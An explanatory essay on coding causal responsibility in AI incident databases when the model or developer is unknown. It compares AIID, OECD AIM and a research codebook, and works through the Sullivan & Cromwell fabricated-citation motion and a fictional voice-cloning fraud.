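# Coding causal responsibility in AI incident records when the model is unknown

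## What an AI incident record says, and what "model unknown" means

An AI incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system allegedly contributed to harm or, in some databases, to near harm. Several public databases collect these events so that researchers, companies and governments can look for patterns and keep the same failures from recurring. Each event has an incident record, which is based on one or more published sources, mostly news articles. Coding a record means following written rules to give it fixed labels for who built the system, who used it and who was harmed, so that the records can be searched and counted.

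Coding gets harder when the sources lack a fact needed to fill in a field. For example, a reporter may establish that a lawyer filed a brief citing invented cases but never learn which chatbot produced them. The coder still has to decide what to enter as the system's developer, and that choice affects any later count of whose products appear in harmful events.

### How a news report becomes a record

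Human editors run the AI Incident Database (AIID). In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), Paeth, Atherton and colleagues counted more than 750 incidents, drawn from over 3,000 reports. By August 2026, the incident numbering had passed 1,500. Atherton and McGregor set out the current rules in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026). They define a report as a source document, and editors preserve its wording. An incident record is the editors' own short account of the event, with a title, a date and a description of about 500 characters. Several reports can belong to one record, so a second newspaper story or a later lawsuit does not normally create a second incident.

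Four fields in an AIID record identify actors and systems: the alleged developer, the alleged deployer, the alleged harmed or nearly harmed parties, and the implicated systems. All four use a shared list of names, and a name's role is shown by the field it appears in. For example, ChatGPT goes under implicated systems and OpenAI under developer. Editors try to pair each specific name with a general label, or role class, so that "Waymo LLC" appears alongside "Automated driving system developers". When they have no specific name, they can enter the role class alone.

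The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), is largely automated. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news-tracking service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small language model discards groups that seem unrelated to AI harm, and a larger model sorts the rest into incidents, where harm occurred, and hazards, where it plausibly could. The models then repeat both steps on each article, and the group receives the majority label. Another model uses three articles from different outlets to write the title, summary and labels. The OECD does not independently verify the articles' accuracy.

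The third database is the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository. Paeth and colleagues describe it as an index of similar public reports, compiled by different methods. *Why We Need to Know More*, a 2022 comparison of database fields, lists only one entry for responsible parties in the AIAAIC Repository, "Operator(s)". For the AIID, it lists the system developer, the named entities and the party responsible for the system.

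Because of these designs, a missing developer name means different things in the two databases. AIID has a field for the developer, so a record that names none has a gap in that field. AIM's records have labels for industry, harm type and affected stakeholders, and a company that made or used the system may appear only in the machine-written title or summary, if at all. If someone merges the databases and counts the records with no known developer, the total will partly reflect differences in the forms.

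### Roles, causes and blame

Four roles recur below. The developer built or supplied the AI system. The deployer put the system to use in the event. An upstream provider supplied a component, such as a general-purpose language model, used in another firm's system. An infrastructure provider supplied computing, hosting or distribution that the system or its output depended on.

One ordinary product can involve all four. A legal-technology company might build a research assistant on another firm's language model, run it on rented servers and sell it to a law firm, whose lawyers use it to write a brief. The AIID has no separate field for the upstream provider or the infrastructure provider. Its definition of a developer is broad enough to include a firm that trained the underlying model, and it records infrastructure under implicated systems. Several of the boundaries between these roles differ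 from one coding scheme to another.

A party has a role in an incident, and so causal responsibility, if it contributed to the harm. Legal liability depends on what the law required of each party and on what someone can prove. Blame is a moral judgement about whether a party should have acted otherwise. The three often differ. A court can hold a lawyer to account for a false citation without learning which program invented it, because the lawyer had a duty to check the citation whichever program produced it. A company may have made the tool used in a fraud without breaking any law or doing anything a reasonable person would condemn.

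Atherton and McGregor give AIID editors a but-for test. The editor imagines the event without the system's action, output, omission or delegated authority, and asks whether this specific harm would probably still have occurred in substantially the same way. If not, the AI system was "implicated", even if it was not the main cause. Suppose a company gathers employee data for an AI project and the data leaks through misconfigured access controls. The event falls outside the database because the AI played no part in the leak. If a chatbot with access to the data had given it to a stranger, the event would qualify. Atherton and McGregor add that calling a system "implicated" does not establish that it had a technical defect or that its developer broke the law.

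The test is deliberately loose ("probably", "substantially"), which suits editors who work from news stories. It also doesn't specify what to imagine in the system's place. If the editor imagines no AI at all, an invented citation in a brief passes easily. If the editor imagines that the lawyer would have used a rival chatbot instead, much the same harm might have followed, so no particular product would pass. The first reading is the sensible one for deciding whether an event belongs in an AI incident database. But under that reading, a record can pass with its developer field empty, because the test can show that AI mattered to the event without showing whose AI it was.

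### Five situations behind one word

"Unknown" is an imprecise entry, because at least five different states of affairs can lie behind it.

Sometimes the people involved know which tool they used but have not told anyone. In the OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Case Law Submitted in California Insurance Lawsuit* (2026), AIM's summary of a Los Angeles insurance case attributes the fabricated citations to "an AI legal research tool" without naming it. The lawyers who used the tool presumably know its name.

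In other cases, the reporting names the product but not the model inside it. The OECD's *Chicago Housing Authority Lawyers Cite Fake AI-Generated Case in Court Filing* (2025) identifies ChatGPT as the source of a nonexistent case in a motion. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers Apologize for Fake AI Quotes in Trump Mass Layoffs Case* (2026) reports that a lawyer told a federal judge in May 2026 that he had used Anthropic's Claude Console to draft a motion containing fake quotations. These product names identify the developer but not the model that wrote the text, because a company can replace the model and keep the brand. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers against assuming that a system named in 2022 is technically the same as one with the same name in 2026. A researcher can count incidents per company without knowing the model, but needs to know it to find out whether newer models fabricate fewer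 citations.

A source may also describe an actor without naming it. AIM's summary of the insurance case refers to the people who filed the false citations only as attorneys representing State Farm. AIID editors use role classes for such actors, such as "scammers" or "chatbot developers". A role class identifies what the party did in the event, but no one can add it to a particular firm's total.

The situation is harder when people dispute that AI was involved at all. The missing model name is then a minor problem, since there may have been no model. For example, a politician may call an embarrassing recording a deepfake, meaning synthetic media that imitates a real person, and detection software may classify it as one. Atherton and McGregor caution that a detector's output may not be enough to state as fact that media is AI-generated. If evidence is later discredited, such as a forensic report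 that turns out to be a forgery, they say editors should revise the record to show the doubt, and may have to reclassify it or remove it from the incident collection.

Finally, the model may be unknown because nobody looked for it. Many older AIID records predate the current practice for recording implicated systems, and an editor who corrects such a record for some other reason doesn't have to research the missing entry. AIM has a similar problem. Its software writes the summary and labels when it adds an event, and attaches further articles for only about four days, so if a law firm named its tool in court a month later, the record would probably stay as it was.

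In a downloaded spreadsheet, these situations can look the same, as an empty cell or a general label. AIID editors may explain a gap in a note, but they don't have to, and the current rules discourage the tag "Unknown". Paeth and colleagues argue that uncertainty in incident reporting, including uncertainty about the systems' technical details, is unavoidable. That is true of reporting as a whole but less true of any given blank, which an hour's search or one question to a law firm might fill.

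### Two cases to code

The first case is real. On 9 April 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court in *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited*, where it represented the company's liquidators. Boies Schiller Flexner, a rival firm in the case, found errors in the motion. On 18 April Andrew Dietderich, a Sullivan & Cromwell partner, wrote to the judge to apologise.

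That letter, Sullivan & Cromwell (2026), is the best evidence of what happened. Dietderich told the judge that the errors included AI "hallucinations", which he defined as fabricated citations, misquoted authorities and nonexistent legal sources. He wrote that the firm's lawyers had not followed its AI policies and that a separate citation review had missed the problem. He referred only to "AI tools", without naming any tool or the lawyer who had used one. Reuters, in a story carried by Insurance Journal (2026), reported that the firm had not immediately responded to questions. The Star's *AI ‘hallucinations’ created errors in court filing, top law firm says* (2026) reported that a spokesperson declined to comment and that it was unclear which tool the firm had used.

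The firm's admission in the letter establishes that AI contributed to the event, but a second, smaller uncertainty remains about the origin of many individual errors. An attached schedule lists the corrections, which Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations’ Letter* (2026) put at roughly 40. About half of them concern the motion. The rest are in other filings, where Dietderich attributed none of the errors to AI. Even within the motion, he blamed some errors wholly or partly on manual mistakes, and the schedule does not mark which ones. One correction changes volume 503 of a law reporter to volume 543, an error that either a language model or a person could make.

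Above the Law also pointed out that Sullivan & Cromwell advises OpenAI on the safe deployment of AI. Although suggestive, this is not evidence of which tool the lawyers used on the motion.

The databases have coded the case quite differently. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1558* lists the developer as "Generative AI developers", a role class. It lists the firm and Dietderich by name as deployers, along with the classes "Law firms" and "Lawyers". The systems it lists as implicated are the firm's own AI-assisted drafting workflow and two general classes of software. AIM's record, the OECD's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes for AI-Generated Errors in Court Filing* (2026), has no entry for a developer, a deployer or a product, and names the firm only in the title and summary.

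The second case is fictional. A worker in a company's accounts office answers a phone call from someone who sounds like her manager and tells her to make an urgent payment, which she does. The caller was a fraudster using an AI clone of the manager's voice, and the company loses the money. Nobody identifies the caller, the cloning tool or the company whose servers ran it.

If we assume the cloning happened, the only open question is who played which part. The harm is clear, and the event passes the but-for test because the worker probably would not have paid a caller who sounded like a stranger. In the bankruptcy case, a named deployer could presumably identify the tool, but here the only person who certainly knows anything about it is a criminal whom nobody has found. The cloning software might have been a commercial product, a free model running on the caller's own computer, or a product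 built on another firm's model. If it was built on another firm's model, the developer and the upstream provider would be different companies, both unknown. If it ran on the caller's own computer, there may have been no hosting company to name.

There are three competing views on what a coder should do in cases like these. The first is that the coder should record only what a source establishes, and for every other identity leave a blank or give only a role class. The second is that the coder should infer the likely cause from the available evidence and label how firm the inference is. The third is that the coder's main task is to get the missing evidence from whoever holds it, such as the deployer, the developer or the infrastructure provider.

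## First view: record only what a source establishes

Supporters of the first view accept that many records will stay incomplete because they think entering the wrong developer is worse than leaving the field blank. Someone may fill in a blank later, but a coder who enters the wrong company accuses that company, often when nobody else has. Atherton and McGregor state that the AIID's governing principle is to record publicly documented allegations without judging every claim in them. If an editor guesses that a law firm used ChatGPT, OpenAI will appear under "alleged developer" as though a journalist or a court had accused it, when only the editor has.

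The wrong name then spreads, because researchers build on these records. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged three public databases into 9,001 incidents. Where an incident involved a company that reports to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, they checked whether the company had mentioned that kind of risk in its filings. In such a dataset, a wrong name could make a company seem to have failed to disclose the risk of a harm it had no part in. Allmendinger and colleagues identified the companies from the records and articles instead of copying the databases' labels, but not every user of the data will be so careful. Others will work from a downloaded copy, which won't include later corrections to the live site.

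A wrong name is also hard to withdraw, because a filled field looks finished and editors have no reason to reopen it. They can see that a blank field still needs an entry, and Atherton and McGregor tell them to revise the tags when a developer becomes known. The wrongly named company could complain, but without the customer's help it would struggle to prove that the customer's office had not used its product.

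Recording only what a source establishes protects companies from the coder's guesses but not from a reporter's mistakes. If a newspaper wrongly names a product, even a coder who follows the strictest rules will enter it.

### Two sets of rules

Atherton and McGregor forbid editors to infer a developer from a law firm's clients, the visual style of an output or a product's prevalence in the market. An editor who always named the developer of the most popular chatbot would attribute every unexplained incident to one company, even though that developer may well be the best guess in any one case.

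When no source names the developer, the editor enters a role class if a source supports one. Each class requires different evidence. "Generative AI developers" requires only that the type of technology is clear. "Voice cloning technology developers" requires a source establishing that someone cloned or imitated a particular voice. Without such a source, the editor uses a broader class for synthetic audio. If even the role is uncertain, the editor leaves the field empty.

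When the only evidence of AI involvement is one party's claim, the guide provides a template for an optional note that attributes the claim to its source and adds that nobody has publicly identified the model or developer. This approach is fairly new. In 2024, Paeth and colleagues, including Atherton and McGregor, wrote that the core AIID editing method did not explicitly address such uncertainty and left it to people who classified the records afterwards.

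Allmendinger and colleagues wrote their codebook for language models, which did most of the coding. For each incident, the model receives a packet containing the database records and the full text of the linked articles. For every label, it must quote verbatim the shortest passage that states the fact and give the passage's source. If the passage isn't in the packet, the label is void. If no passage supports a value, the model must enter "unknown" and may not use general knowledge. This last rule matters because a language model's training data covers the AI industry well enough for it to generate a plausible developer for almost any incident.

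A text search can confirm that a quotation appears in the source, but the quotation can still be irrelevant. Above the Law's article on the Sullivan & Cromwell motion mentions that the firm advises OpenAI. A coder could accurately quote that sentence as evidence that OpenAI supplied the tool. To prevent this, a separate rule requires coders to leave out any party that the material names but does not show acting in the incident.

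*Incident 771* in the AI Incident Database shows how quotations would help readers check a record. It concerns Noelle Martin, who found deepfake pornography of herself online in 2017, and it lists Stanford University, the Max Planck Institute, the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, Face2Face, FaceApp and Zao as alleged developers. The one attached report may justify all six names, but a reader has to search it for each name to find out. With a quotation beside each name, the reader could see at once whether the report said that an institution's software made these videos or only mentioned the institution when explaining the technology.

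Neither rule set is completely literal. If an article mentions ChatGPT but not OpenAI, the coder still enters OpenAI. Allmendinger and colleagues tell coders to record the company responsible for a brand, such as Meta for Instagram. They also have coders record any chatbot or deepfake generator as "deep learning", even if the article doesn't use the term. These steps rely on outside knowledge, but anyone can check that knowledge, and it holds for every incident involving the product. Identifying which product a particular lawyer used is different because the answer depends on the facts of that incident.

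### Whether "scammers" is an answer

The two rule sets differ on how to treat descriptions that fall short of a name. Allmendinger and colleagues give each actor a status. "Named" means the material names the party or singles it out. "Described" means the material refers to a specific party without naming it, and their example is "a US regional bank". "Unknown" means the material gives either no information about the actor or only a category, and their example of a category is "scammers".

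Atherton and McGregor list "scammers" among the role classes that convey real information. The entry describes what the deployer was doing, and someone studying fraud can use it to find similar events.

The groups differ because they use the data for different purposes. Allmendinger and colleagues needed to connect incidents to particular companies, which a category doesn't identify. An AIID editor wants people to find the record. But the codebook's status for the actor doesn't show whether the unknown party was a criminal or, say, an employer, although a separate field for misuse recovers part of this. The AIID's classes don't distinguish a particular party that nobody has named from a general type of party.

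A Hong Kong case shows that second loss. A cloned voice reportedly helped deceive a bank manager in a $35 million fraud. In an older copy of its pages, the AI Incident Database listed the deployer as "Unknown transnational fraud ring". By June 2026 it had changed this to "Transnational fraud rings". The new label follows the rule that classes should be plural, and it is easier to reuse. But it drops the detail that a single ring was responsible, which an investigator could follow up. Under the codebook's definitions, a coder could reasonably have called that ring "described".

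The role class seems the better choice for a general-purpose database, since most readers will search by type of event. A second field recording whether the source meant a specific party would take an editor a few seconds to fill in and would keep both kinds of information.

### Empty fields and "Unknown" tags

An empty field cannot show whether anyone looked for the missing information. An editor could record the search in the optional note, but researchers can't easily count free text. The template also has no place for a date, so a later editor can't tell how old the search is.

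The older practice at the AI Incident Database (AIID) was to fill the field with a tag such as "Unknown AI developers". But every tag in the AIID is an entity with its own page and list of incidents, just as a company is. An older copy of the *Unknown AI developers* page lists this "entity" as the developer behind a manipulated video of a Moldovan minister, a Mexican cartel's fraud operations, invented disaster reports in Sichuan and a fake CNN election graphic. The only connection between these events is that nobody knew who made the software. In a ranking of developers by number of incidents, the tag would appear alongside real firms.

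The same page also lists the "Unknown AI developers" tag as a deployer in two incidents, one about neo-Nazi accounts on TikTok and the other about a soldier accused of generating abuse images. The accounts and the soldier are listed as developers, so the roles look reversed. Editors apparently didn't notice, though they might have if the deployer field had named a real company.

The tags also failed as a way to count unknown developers, because editors had created so many variants. For the makers of voice-cloning software alone, the AI Incident Database had *Unknown voice cloning technology developers*, the singular *Unknown voice cloning technology developer* and *Unknown AI voice cloning developers*. It also had *Unnamed deepfake technology developers* alongside "Unknown" versions of the same label. Some incidents carried two such tags for what may have been one unidentified company. Anyone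 who wanted to count the incidents with no known developer had to find all the variants and then remove the duplicates.

Atherton and McGregor now prioritise cleaning up generic "Unknown", "Unspecified", "Unnamed" and "None" tags, which they say carry little information and distort the counts. They make an exception for some anonymised victims. The clean-up began before the current guide appeared. By July 2026, the AI Incident Database had renamed "Unknown deepfake creators" to *Deepfake creators*, although "Unknown AI developers" and "Unknown Dark Web users" still appeared among the related entities. The renamed page also still listed deepfake creators as developers in several incidents, whereas the current guide treats them only as deployers.

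Role classes reduce the problem but don't remove it, because a class is an entity too. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 496*, about deepfake pornography of a college student, has three developer classes and no named developer, so a simple tally would count three developers. Pairing classes with named companies adds a difficulty that the old tags did not have. In an incident about copied actors' voices, the database lists both the company Lovo and "Voice cloning technology developers" as developers. The total for that class therefore includes incidents whose developer is known. To count only the unknowns, a researcher has to find the records that list classes but no named developer.

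The codebook handles this better because it keeps the status separate from the name, so a researcher can count the "unknown" entries without treating "unknown" as a company. The status is also some evidence of a search, since the coder has to read the whole packet before assigning it. For a 2018 accident in which a warehouse robot punctured a can of bear repellent, Allmendinger and colleagues name Amazon as the deployer and mark the robot's provider "unknown", noting that "the maker of the automated machine is not stated". A reader learns much more from this than from a blank. But the search covered only the packet, so the entry can't show whether a phone call to Amazon would have identified the maker.

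The AIID could add a status field and keep its role classes, so the choice between blanks and "Unknown" tags exists partly because of how the database stores names. Until it adds one, leaving the field empty with a dated note is more honest, though busy editors will probably complete that option least often.

### The bias toward whatever the press named

The main objection to strict coding is that it lets reporters decide which developers are recorded. Reporters are more likely to name a famous product than an obscure one, and they can name only what someone tells them. For an incident in which AI-generated voices helped to expose voice actors' private details, the AIID lists ElevenLabs as the developer and the deployer as "Unknown". The incident therefore appears on ElevenLabs' page, while a rival whose software did the same thing would have no incident recorded against it if the coverage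 were too vague to identify it.

Strict rules also make a developer look safer if its customers don't say which tool they used. One lawyer told a judge that he had drafted a motion with Claude Console, so a strict coder adds that case to Anthropic's total. Sullivan & Cromwell did not name its tool, so the coder adds its case to no company's total.

Defenders of the strict view can accept all this and reply that guessing would not help. Suppose 100 scams involve voice cloning, 50 with product A and 50 with product B. Reporters identify the product in 40 cases, and because A is better known, they name A in 30 and B in 10. Strict coding wrongly makes A appear to be involved in three times as many scams as B. If the coder divides the other 60 cases in the same proportion, the totals become 75 and 25, which repeats the error but makes it appear to rest on more evidence. Assigning all 60 to the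 likelier product is worse, because it gives 90 and 10. If the coder leaves the product in those cases as unknown, a reader can at least work out that A's true total is between 30 and 90 and B's is between 10 and 70, which are wide ranges but include the correct figure of 50.

This reply is effective against guesses based on popularity but weaker against guesses based on evidence from the incident itself, such as a technical trace in a recording, because that evidence need not share the reporters' bias. It also requires that readers can see the 60 unidentified cases. Someone looking at A's entity page sees only 30 incidents, so the reply depends on the database counting its unknowns properly.

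Strict coding leaves a bias in the data. Allmendinger and colleagues acknowledge that incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. They also report that OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any of the SEC-registered companies except Alphabet. Nobody can tell from these records how much of that is due to the number of people using its products and how much to press attention. Atherton and McGregor tell researchers not to present incident counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure, and suggest that editors search local outlets, regulators' documents and non-English sources. More searching would reduce the bias. The warning about safety rates is sound, but it appears in a long guide that someone downloading a spreadsheet may never open.

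### The two cases under each rule set

Applied to the bankruptcy motion and the cloned manager's voice, the rules give these entries:

| Case and role | Role-class rules (AIID) | Quotation rules |
|---|---|---|
| Motion: deployer | Sullivan & Cromwell, plus "Law firms" | Sullivan & Cromwell (named) |
| Motion: developer | "Generative AI developers" | Unknown |
| Motion: upstream provider | No separate field | Unknown |
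| Voice: deployer | "Scammers" | Unknown |
| Voice: developer | "Voice cloning technology developers" | Unknown |
| Voice: upstream provider | No separate field | Unknown |

Both sets of rules exclude OpenAI in the bankruptcy case. The firm's letter provides the quotation for the deployer. Its phrase "AI tools" describes only a category, so the codebook treats the provider as unknown.

The AIID's actual record also lists Andrew Dietderich, the partner who wrote the letter, as a deployer. Atherton and McGregor allow a tag for a lawyer who signs and files a defective brief, if that lawyer is central to the event. In the letter, Dietderich apologises for the motion but does not say who used the AI. On a strict reading, listing him requires support from the motion or another source. A coder following the codebook would probably list only the firm, because the codebook assigns the role to the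 party under whose authority someone used the system.

The two approaches differ more in the voice case. An editor at the AI Incident Database can fill in both main roles, deployer and developer, and group the record with many similar ones. Recent voice-fraud records there list "Cybercriminals" as deployer and "Voice cloning technology developers" as developer. The editor can name this class of developer only because the case stipulates that the caller cloned the manager's voice. If the worker had reported only that the caller sounded like the manager, the editor would first need a source for the claim that AI was involved.

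Under the codebook, a coder would record every role in the voice case as "unknown", so any study of particular companies would omit the incident. The codebook's example suggests "unknown" for the caller too, since "a fraudster" is barely more specific than "scammers". A coder might still argue for "described" because the source refers to one specific person.

If police later found a commercial cloning product on the caller's laptop, the AIID editor would add the product and its maker alongside the existing role class. A coder using the codebook would change the provider's status to "named" and attach the sentence that identified the product.

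## Second view: infer the likely cause and mark how sure the coder is

Under strict rules, the record of the cloned voice gives a bank or a software company almost nothing to act on. Supporters of the second view think this defeats the purpose of keeping records. Engineers need to know why a system failed to prevent the next failure, and outsiders seldom learn the exact cause. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, compared AI with aviation, where mandatory reports have long included investigators' findings. AI had no such mandate, so they proposed that experts infer likely causes from public reports. If coders entered only the causes stated in a source, many records would describe a harm without giving a cause.

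Waiting for better evidence won't always help. Paeth and colleagues point out that a system's logs may record too little, or that someone may destroy them, so some causes would stay unknown even if the law required companies to report. They also note that causation is counterfactual, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the AI. An editor who applies the but-for test is therefore making an inference, even under the strict rules.

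Mistakes about causes also tend to do less harm than accusing the wrong company. Suppose a coder writes that a translation tool probably failed because its training data contained too little of one dialect. A team building another tool can test it on that dialect, and if the coder was wrong, the team loses an afternoon. This argument depends on readers treating the cause as something to test, and it is weaker when the record also names the company, because "limited training data" beside Facebook's name is a claim about Facebook's engineering.

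### Goals, methods and failures

Pittaras and McGregor's Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy has three sets of labels. A goal is what the system was for, such as face recognition. A method is a technique its makers used to build it, such as a transformer, the neural network design behind most language models. A failure cause is a technical reason for the harm, such as "concept drift", where conditions change after training and the patterns a model learned no longer fit. Coders nearly always know the goal and can often find out the method, but identifying the failure cause usually takes expert analysis.

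The coder works through the labels in that order and uses each answer to narrow the next. Pittaras and McGregor show this with an incident from 2017. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man who had posted "good morning" on Facebook, according to the news story in the AI Incident Database's *Report 1301*. Facebook's software had translated his Arabic greeting into Hebrew as "attack them".

1. The coder reads the reports and enters the goal, "Translation".
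2. The coder searches the database for earlier incidents with the same goal. One concerns gender bias in Google Translate, and the other a Chinese app that translated "black foreigner" as a racial slur.
3. Specialists contribute what they know about translation systems, including their trouble with languages that have little training data.
4. The coder chooses the methods, "Neural Network" and "Distributional Learning" (learning what words mean from the words around them). One report helps here, because it mentions that Facebook had announced a move to neural translation.
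5. The coder searches again, this time for incidents with the same methods.
6. The coder chooses the failure causes, "Distributional Bias" (roughly, a skew in the data that the model reproduces) and "Limited Training Data".

For each label, the coder attaches the supporting passage, a comment explaining the choice and a confidence label. "Known" means the coder is nearly certain, and "potential" means the coder thinks the label probably applies. The coder can use either word even if no source has established the fact. Allmendinger and colleagues' codebook bans general knowledge, so a coder following it would have to stop at the third step.

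The published example omits the confidence labels, but the passages suggest what they should be. "Translation" and "Neural Network" could be "known". "Limited Training Data" looks like "potential" at most, because the passage behind it says that Arabic's many dialects make machine translation hard, which is a problem for every company that translates Arabic. The only cause given in another passage is "a software malfunction". The taxonomy covers only technical causes, so it has no label for the police's decision to act on the translation.

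McGregor co-wrote both this taxonomy and the guide that forbids editors from guessing who the developer is. The two are compatible because GMF has no field for a company's name. The AI Incident Database also stores GMF labels separately from its core record, and the people who contributed each taxonomy are responsible for it.

### How many incidents have GMF labels

Pittaras and McGregor began with 41 incidents, about 12% of the database at the time. They marked 48.68% of the labels "known" and 51.32% "potential". That even split makes the causes look more certain than they were. The averages per incident (1.20 goals, 2.43 methods and 3.78 failure causes) imply about 304 labels, of which 148 were "known". If nearly all of the roughly 49 goal labels were "known", only about two in five of the method and cause labels were.

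Paeth and colleagues report that 188 incidents, about a quarter of the AI Incident Database, had GMF labels by September 2024. The database's *GMF* page now gives counts for the most common labels but no total. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counts 1,366 incidents in the database in March 2026 and describes its taxonomy labels as underused. If coders had labeled no more incidents since September 2024, GMF would cover about 14% of the database. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found that no taxonomy covered the full database.

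Pittaras and McGregor reported that coding an incident took three to five minutes when suitable labels existed and 20 to 30 minutes when the coder had to create them. At the faster rate, one person could code all 1,366 incidents in roughly 70 to 115 hours, so coding time alone doesn't explain the gap. The first coders were PhD-level researchers and engineers, who are harder to recruit than ordinary volunteers, and newer technology needs new labels.

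Many incidents also fall outside the taxonomy. Paeth and colleagues note that GMF covers technical failures, whereas a deepfake can do harm when the software works as intended. This is a serious limitation because the MIT AI Risk Repository reports that deepfake video generation is now the most common purpose among the AIID's incidents.

### Entity, intent and timing

The MIT causal taxonomy, from the same repository, can classify deepfakes because it requires much less detail. "Entity" is the main cause, either AI or a human. "Intent" is whether the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal. "Timing" is whether the cause arose before or after deployment. A coder can answer "human, intentional, post-deployment" for the cloned voice without knowing who the caller was or which tool the caller used. Those three answers distinguish fraud from malfunction without blaming any company.

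Each question also allows the answer "Other". Under entity, this means the cause was neither human nor AI, or was ambiguous. Under intent and timing, it means the information was missing or both answers applied. A researcher who finds "Other" under intent therefore can't tell whether the intent was unknown or the harm had both intended and unintended parts.

Coders rarely use "Other". On the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page, which covers 988 incidents, they entered it for entity in 8, for intent in 12 and for timing in 8. About 1% is surprisingly low for records based on news stories. The taxonomy's wording may be part of the reason. Coders record which entity a source *presents* as the main cause, so they can follow a reporter's framing even when the facts don't settle the question.

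The page also lists 416 incidents as intentional but only 281 as caused by humans. Even if every human-caused incident and all eight "Other" incidents were intentional, at least 127 incidents must be coded as intentional with "AI" as the main cause. The definitions allow this, for instance when someone deliberately programs a system to deceive, but the entity field then doesn't record the person whose intention it was.

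A language model assigned these codes. It reads the reports, summarises the incident and chooses the codes, then rates the severity of the harm in a separate step (Mylius, 2025, *Scalable AI Incident Classification*). It also writes a short justification for each decision, so a reader can trace an error. But its confidence rating covers the whole incident, so a confident code for timing and an uncertain one for intent would share one rating. Mylius's spot checks suggested that the model's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points in about 20% of incidents, but he gave no such figure for the causal codes. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a later MIT pilot that compared language models with two expert reviewers.

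People already use the codes to describe trends. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* reports that the share of intentional incidents has risen every year since 2021, as has the share attributed to humans. AI fraud may well be increasing, but growing interest in deepfakes among journalists could produce the same rise. According to the repository, the reports are a biased sample and users should check any pattern by other means.

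### Fault trees

Engineers in other fields use a fault tree to find possible causes. The analyst puts the failure at the top of a diagram and works down through the events that could have produced it. An AND gate joins events that must all happen, and an OR gate joins events when any one of them is enough.

In a simple fault tree for the Sullivan & Cromwell motion, the top event would be a false citation reaching the court. For that to happen, a false citation must enter the draft and the firm's review must miss it. The first condition has an OR gate below it, because a language model could invent the citation or a person could mistype it. The tree therefore has two minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of basic events that cause the failure. One is an invented citation that the review misses, and the other is a typing error that the review misses. Because both include the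 review's failure, a better review would block either route. The firm can learn this even if no one knows which AI tool its lawyers used.

Drawing such trees by hand is slow. Mylius (2024), in *Root Cause Analysis of AI Safety Incidents*, proposed using language models to read incident reports and infer potential causes, which researchers could then combine across incidents. Sidhu and colleagues describe the work as a demonstration of fault-tree analysis in which a language model supplies candidate causes. Mylius presented the approach as scalable, as long as users keep its shortcomings in mind.

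A candidate cause is only a possibility. Fault trees usually show what can go wrong. *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) adds a formal theory of when one event actually caused another, to explain why something has gone wrong. In the bankruptcy case, the tree contains both the invented citation and the typing error, but someone would have to look at the drafts to find out which of them turned volume 503 into volume 543.

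*Facilitating Fault Tree Analysis with Generative AI* (2026) recommends that a human analyst direct the work while the language model only suggests further causes. This is sensible for a single accident, but for a database of more than a thousand incidents it brings back much of the labour that automation was supposed to save.

### Counting the guesses

"Potential" labels are easy to misuse because people may count them together with known ones. The AIID's GMF page lists "Distributional Bias" as a known failure in 39 incidents and a potential one in 25. A researcher who adds these will report up to 64 incidents, and nearly 40% of that total will be educated guesses. The database helps by storing the two kinds in separate fields, but a chart made from a merged download won't show the difference.

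The obvious remedy is to report "39 known and 25 potential". *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) goes further. It catalogues 487 events involving AI agents (systems that act through software tools) and flags 113 records in which the AI's causal role is debatable. Of the events coded as an agent's own action, 33% involved real harm, or 32% if the debatable records are left out. Reassigning those records in whichever way moves the result furthest gives a range of 27% to 42%, which shows readers how much the estimate depends on disputed judgements.

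GMF users could publish a similar range, 39 to 64, but the true count could fall outside it, because some "known" labels may be wrong and coders may have missed the bias in other incidents. It would help to know how often "potential" labels prove correct. If 60% did, about 15 of the 25 would be right, and the best estimate would be 54. Pittaras and McGregor don't give this rate. Coders can upgrade or downgrade a label when new evidence appears, so a history of those changes would give a rough rate, at least for incidents that someone investigated further.

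### Causes that experts already expect

Reporting guesses separately doesn't help if they are biased in the same direction. GMF coders look up the causes of similar incidents before choosing a cause for a new one. Suppose the first coder wrongly gives "Limited Training Data" as the potential cause of a translation error, and the next three coders find that label and choose it too. The database now has four incidents with the same cause, which looks like a pattern but comes from one guess. A language model could repeat a common explanation across many more incidents, since it has learned from many accounts of how AI systems usually fail.

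Pittaras and McGregor treat disagreement between coders as a sign that the cause is unclear. But they plan to show new coders the labels others have chosen, which could produce agreement without new evidence. It would be better for each coder to choose a cause from the reports alone and save it before looking at similar incidents. Researchers could then see which labels came from the reports and which came from looking at similar incidents.

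A sound generalisation may be wrong about a particular system. General chatbots are known to invent court cases, but a legal research tool that retrieves real cases might instead misquote one. Sullivan & Cromwell's letter mentions both kinds of error, which call for different remedies. Searching for the case would expose an invented one, but only checking the text would expose a false quotation. A coder who assumed the usual chatbot failure could send engineers to fix the wrong thing. Coders can use GMF's comment field to explain whether a cause is merely common in such systems or supported by evidence from this one, but a separate field would let researchers filter on the difference.

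### The two cases with inferred causes

GMF lets coders create labels, so other coders might word these differently:

| Field | Bankruptcy motion | Cloned voice |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Legal research or drafting (known) | Voice generation (known) |
| Method | Language model (known), transformer (potential) | Neural network (known) |
| Technical failure | Fabricated content (known), no automatic citation check (potential) | None |
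| Entity | AI or human | Human |
| Intent | Unintentional | Intentional |
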